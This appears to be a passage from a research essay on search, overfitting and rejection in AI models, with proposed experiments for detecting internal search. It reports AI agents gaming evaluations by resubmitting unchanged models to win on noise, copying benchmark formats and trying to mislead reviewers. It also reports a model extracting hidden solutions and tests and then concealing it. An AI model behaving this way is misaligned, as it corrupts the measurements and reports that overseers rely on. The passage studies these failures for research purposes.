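The critics are right that a wide search needs some way to recognise bad plans, but an agent can lower the risk of choosing one without recognising any, by searching less. A narrow beam keeps a translation program from choosing an empty translation, even though nothing in the program identifies it as bad. However, the agent then misses good candidates that a wider search would find. It also has to judge when to stop searching, which probably requires experience of comparing its scores with actual results.

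### Submitting an answer despite knowing its faults

An AI system may recognise that a score is misleading and submit the answer anyway. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found examples of this among agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception in small language models. A separate evaluator scored each trained model on several benchmarks, and the agents tried to reach the top of a leaderboard.

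A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these.

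Resubmission deliberately exploits the optimiser's curse. The agent that called this a lottery evidently understood that a higher score would not mean a better model. The tactic had little effect on the results, since only one resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard.

The same research also found overfitting without cheating. A team of agents optimised for a single benchmark that measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not optimised for, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

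On several benchmarks, the best methods generalised, but a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For deception, the researchers took methods from different points on the leaderboard and had an AI auditor rate the resulting models in open-ended conversations, with lower ratings meaning safer models. The untrained model was rated 7.5. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard produced a model rated 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner's slightly worse rating than the middle method's resembles overfitting, but the difference is within the margin of error.

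Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

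METR had intended to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

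The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide that it had done so. This suggests that it could sometimes distinguish a real solution from one that only scored well, because it would have had little reason to hide work it considered legitimate.

A model may submit a bad answer because it cannot detect that the answer is bad, or because it detects this but has learned to pursue the score. A more accurate evaluator helps in the first case but does little in the second, where the model needs different incentives. Detection in one part of a network may also have no effect on the output. In the chess puzzles where Leela's policy rejected the correct move, its value head nearly always favoured the position that move led to.

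Giving a model the same problem under two scoring rules could separate the two failures. Visible tests would determine its reward in one version, and new, hidden tests would determine it in the other. A model that submitted an overfitted answer only in the first version probably knew the answer was unreliable, while one that submitted it in both may have missed the problem. The experiment by Bertran and colleagues comes close to this, since their agents overfitted only when told to maximise the validation score at all costs. But those agents also had direct access to the validation examples, so the instruction may not have been the cause.

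METR warned that if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, such as cheating, they might have learned to evade detection instead of stopping.

### What an absence of overfitting could mean

If a model never seems to choose overrated answers, it may not be searching. Alternatively, it may be searching so few candidates that it rarely finds an overrated one, or searching widely and rejecting the overrated ones it finds. The model's answers alone may not show which of the three is happening.

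A model can search without visibly overfitting. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the explorers tried many models, scored them and kept the best, which is a search by any reasonable definition. When they received only scores, their validation results still stayed close to their results on separate data in all eight datasets. Large validation sets probably helped. With 5,000 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.4 percentage points, so the best of 300 equally good models would be overrated by only about 1.2 points.

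The absence of overfitting is therefore weak evidence against search, particularly when the evaluator is accurate. It is stronger evidence if researchers know that the evaluator makes large errors, that the model considers enough candidates to encounter those errors, and that nothing removes the misjudged candidates afterwards. Researchers usually know none of these things about a search inside a language model.

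### When rejection does most of the work

Rejecting a candidate amounts to giving it a very low score. A program that generates answers one at a time and returns the first to pass a test is therefore a search under the definition used here, even if the only possible results are pass and fail.

The label "search" is more useful when the selection contributes more. Picking the one correct answer out of 200, as Gemini did on the AIME problem, supplies log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. Choosing among five programs, as LLM-ERM does, supplies at most 2.3 bits, whereas specifying a 100-character program can take up to 700. LLM-ERM is a search, but most of its ability comes from GPT-5's proposals. Shah made a similar argument about systems that compare a few plans.

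The number of bits can also understate the importance of rejection. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a week-long search for ways to make a 32-billion-parameter model safer on ten measures at once. Additional checks rejected 73 of the 340 scored submissions, nearly always because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. Removing about a fifth of the candidates supplies only 0.35 bits, but it changed which submission won. The highest-scoring submission, at 48.0, was rejected, and the best one that passed scored 21.6.

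This system is a search, but it does not return the highest-scoring candidate, so a useful description has to include the rejection rule. The rule also affects the proposal to retarget a search. If a developer replaced the main score but kept the old rejection rule, that rule might block the best plans for the new goal.

Other systems check their answers but do not search in any useful sense. If a model produces one answer by a stored rule and a check only occasionally stops it, the model is applying a heuristic with a safeguard. Training could also teach the generator to avoid the kinds of answer that a check used to reject. The model's good answers would then no longer depend on comparing or discarding candidates.

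### Experiments that could separate the cases

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by interfering with the check. The predictions below are inferences from the definitions, and assume that the evaluator makes some large errors:

| Intervention | No search | Search over few candidates | Wide search with good rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the check | No increase in overrated answers with more computation | A few overrated answers | Many overrated answers, and more with more computation |
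| Make the model consider more candidates, with the check working | Not applicable | More overrated answers, unless the check catches them | Little change until misleading candidates begin to pass |
| Lower the leading candidate's internal score | No consistent replacement | The runner-up replaces it | The best remaining candidate that passes the check replaces it |

This experiment would be easiest to run on a chain of thought. Researchers could delete the passages in which a model tests its leading answer, let it continue, and count how often it settles on an answer that had looked good but failed the deleted test. They would also need to stop the model from writing the test again. As a control, they could delete passages of the same length that contain no test, to measure how much of the effect came from the missing check.

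Researchers could test a single forward pass by training a small network on puzzles with a misleading cue. The cue would usually indicate a good move, but a second feature would show when it was wrong. If the network learned to look ahead and reject the misleading moves, ablating the components that carry the second feature should make it choose those moves again, and it should make more of these mistakes when it compares more moves. A network that had learned a stored rule for combining the cue and the feature would also make mistakes after the ablation, but the number should not depend on how many moves it had compared.

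A model that uses the look-elsewhere correction has to represent how uncertain a score is separately from the score, which allows a more specific test. If researchers increase the represented uncertainty of the leading candidate, the model should switch to a more certain one, and it should switch more readily when comparing 40 candidates than when comparing five. Researchers would first have to find where the model represents its uncertainty, and they could miss it for the same reasons they could miss the candidates.
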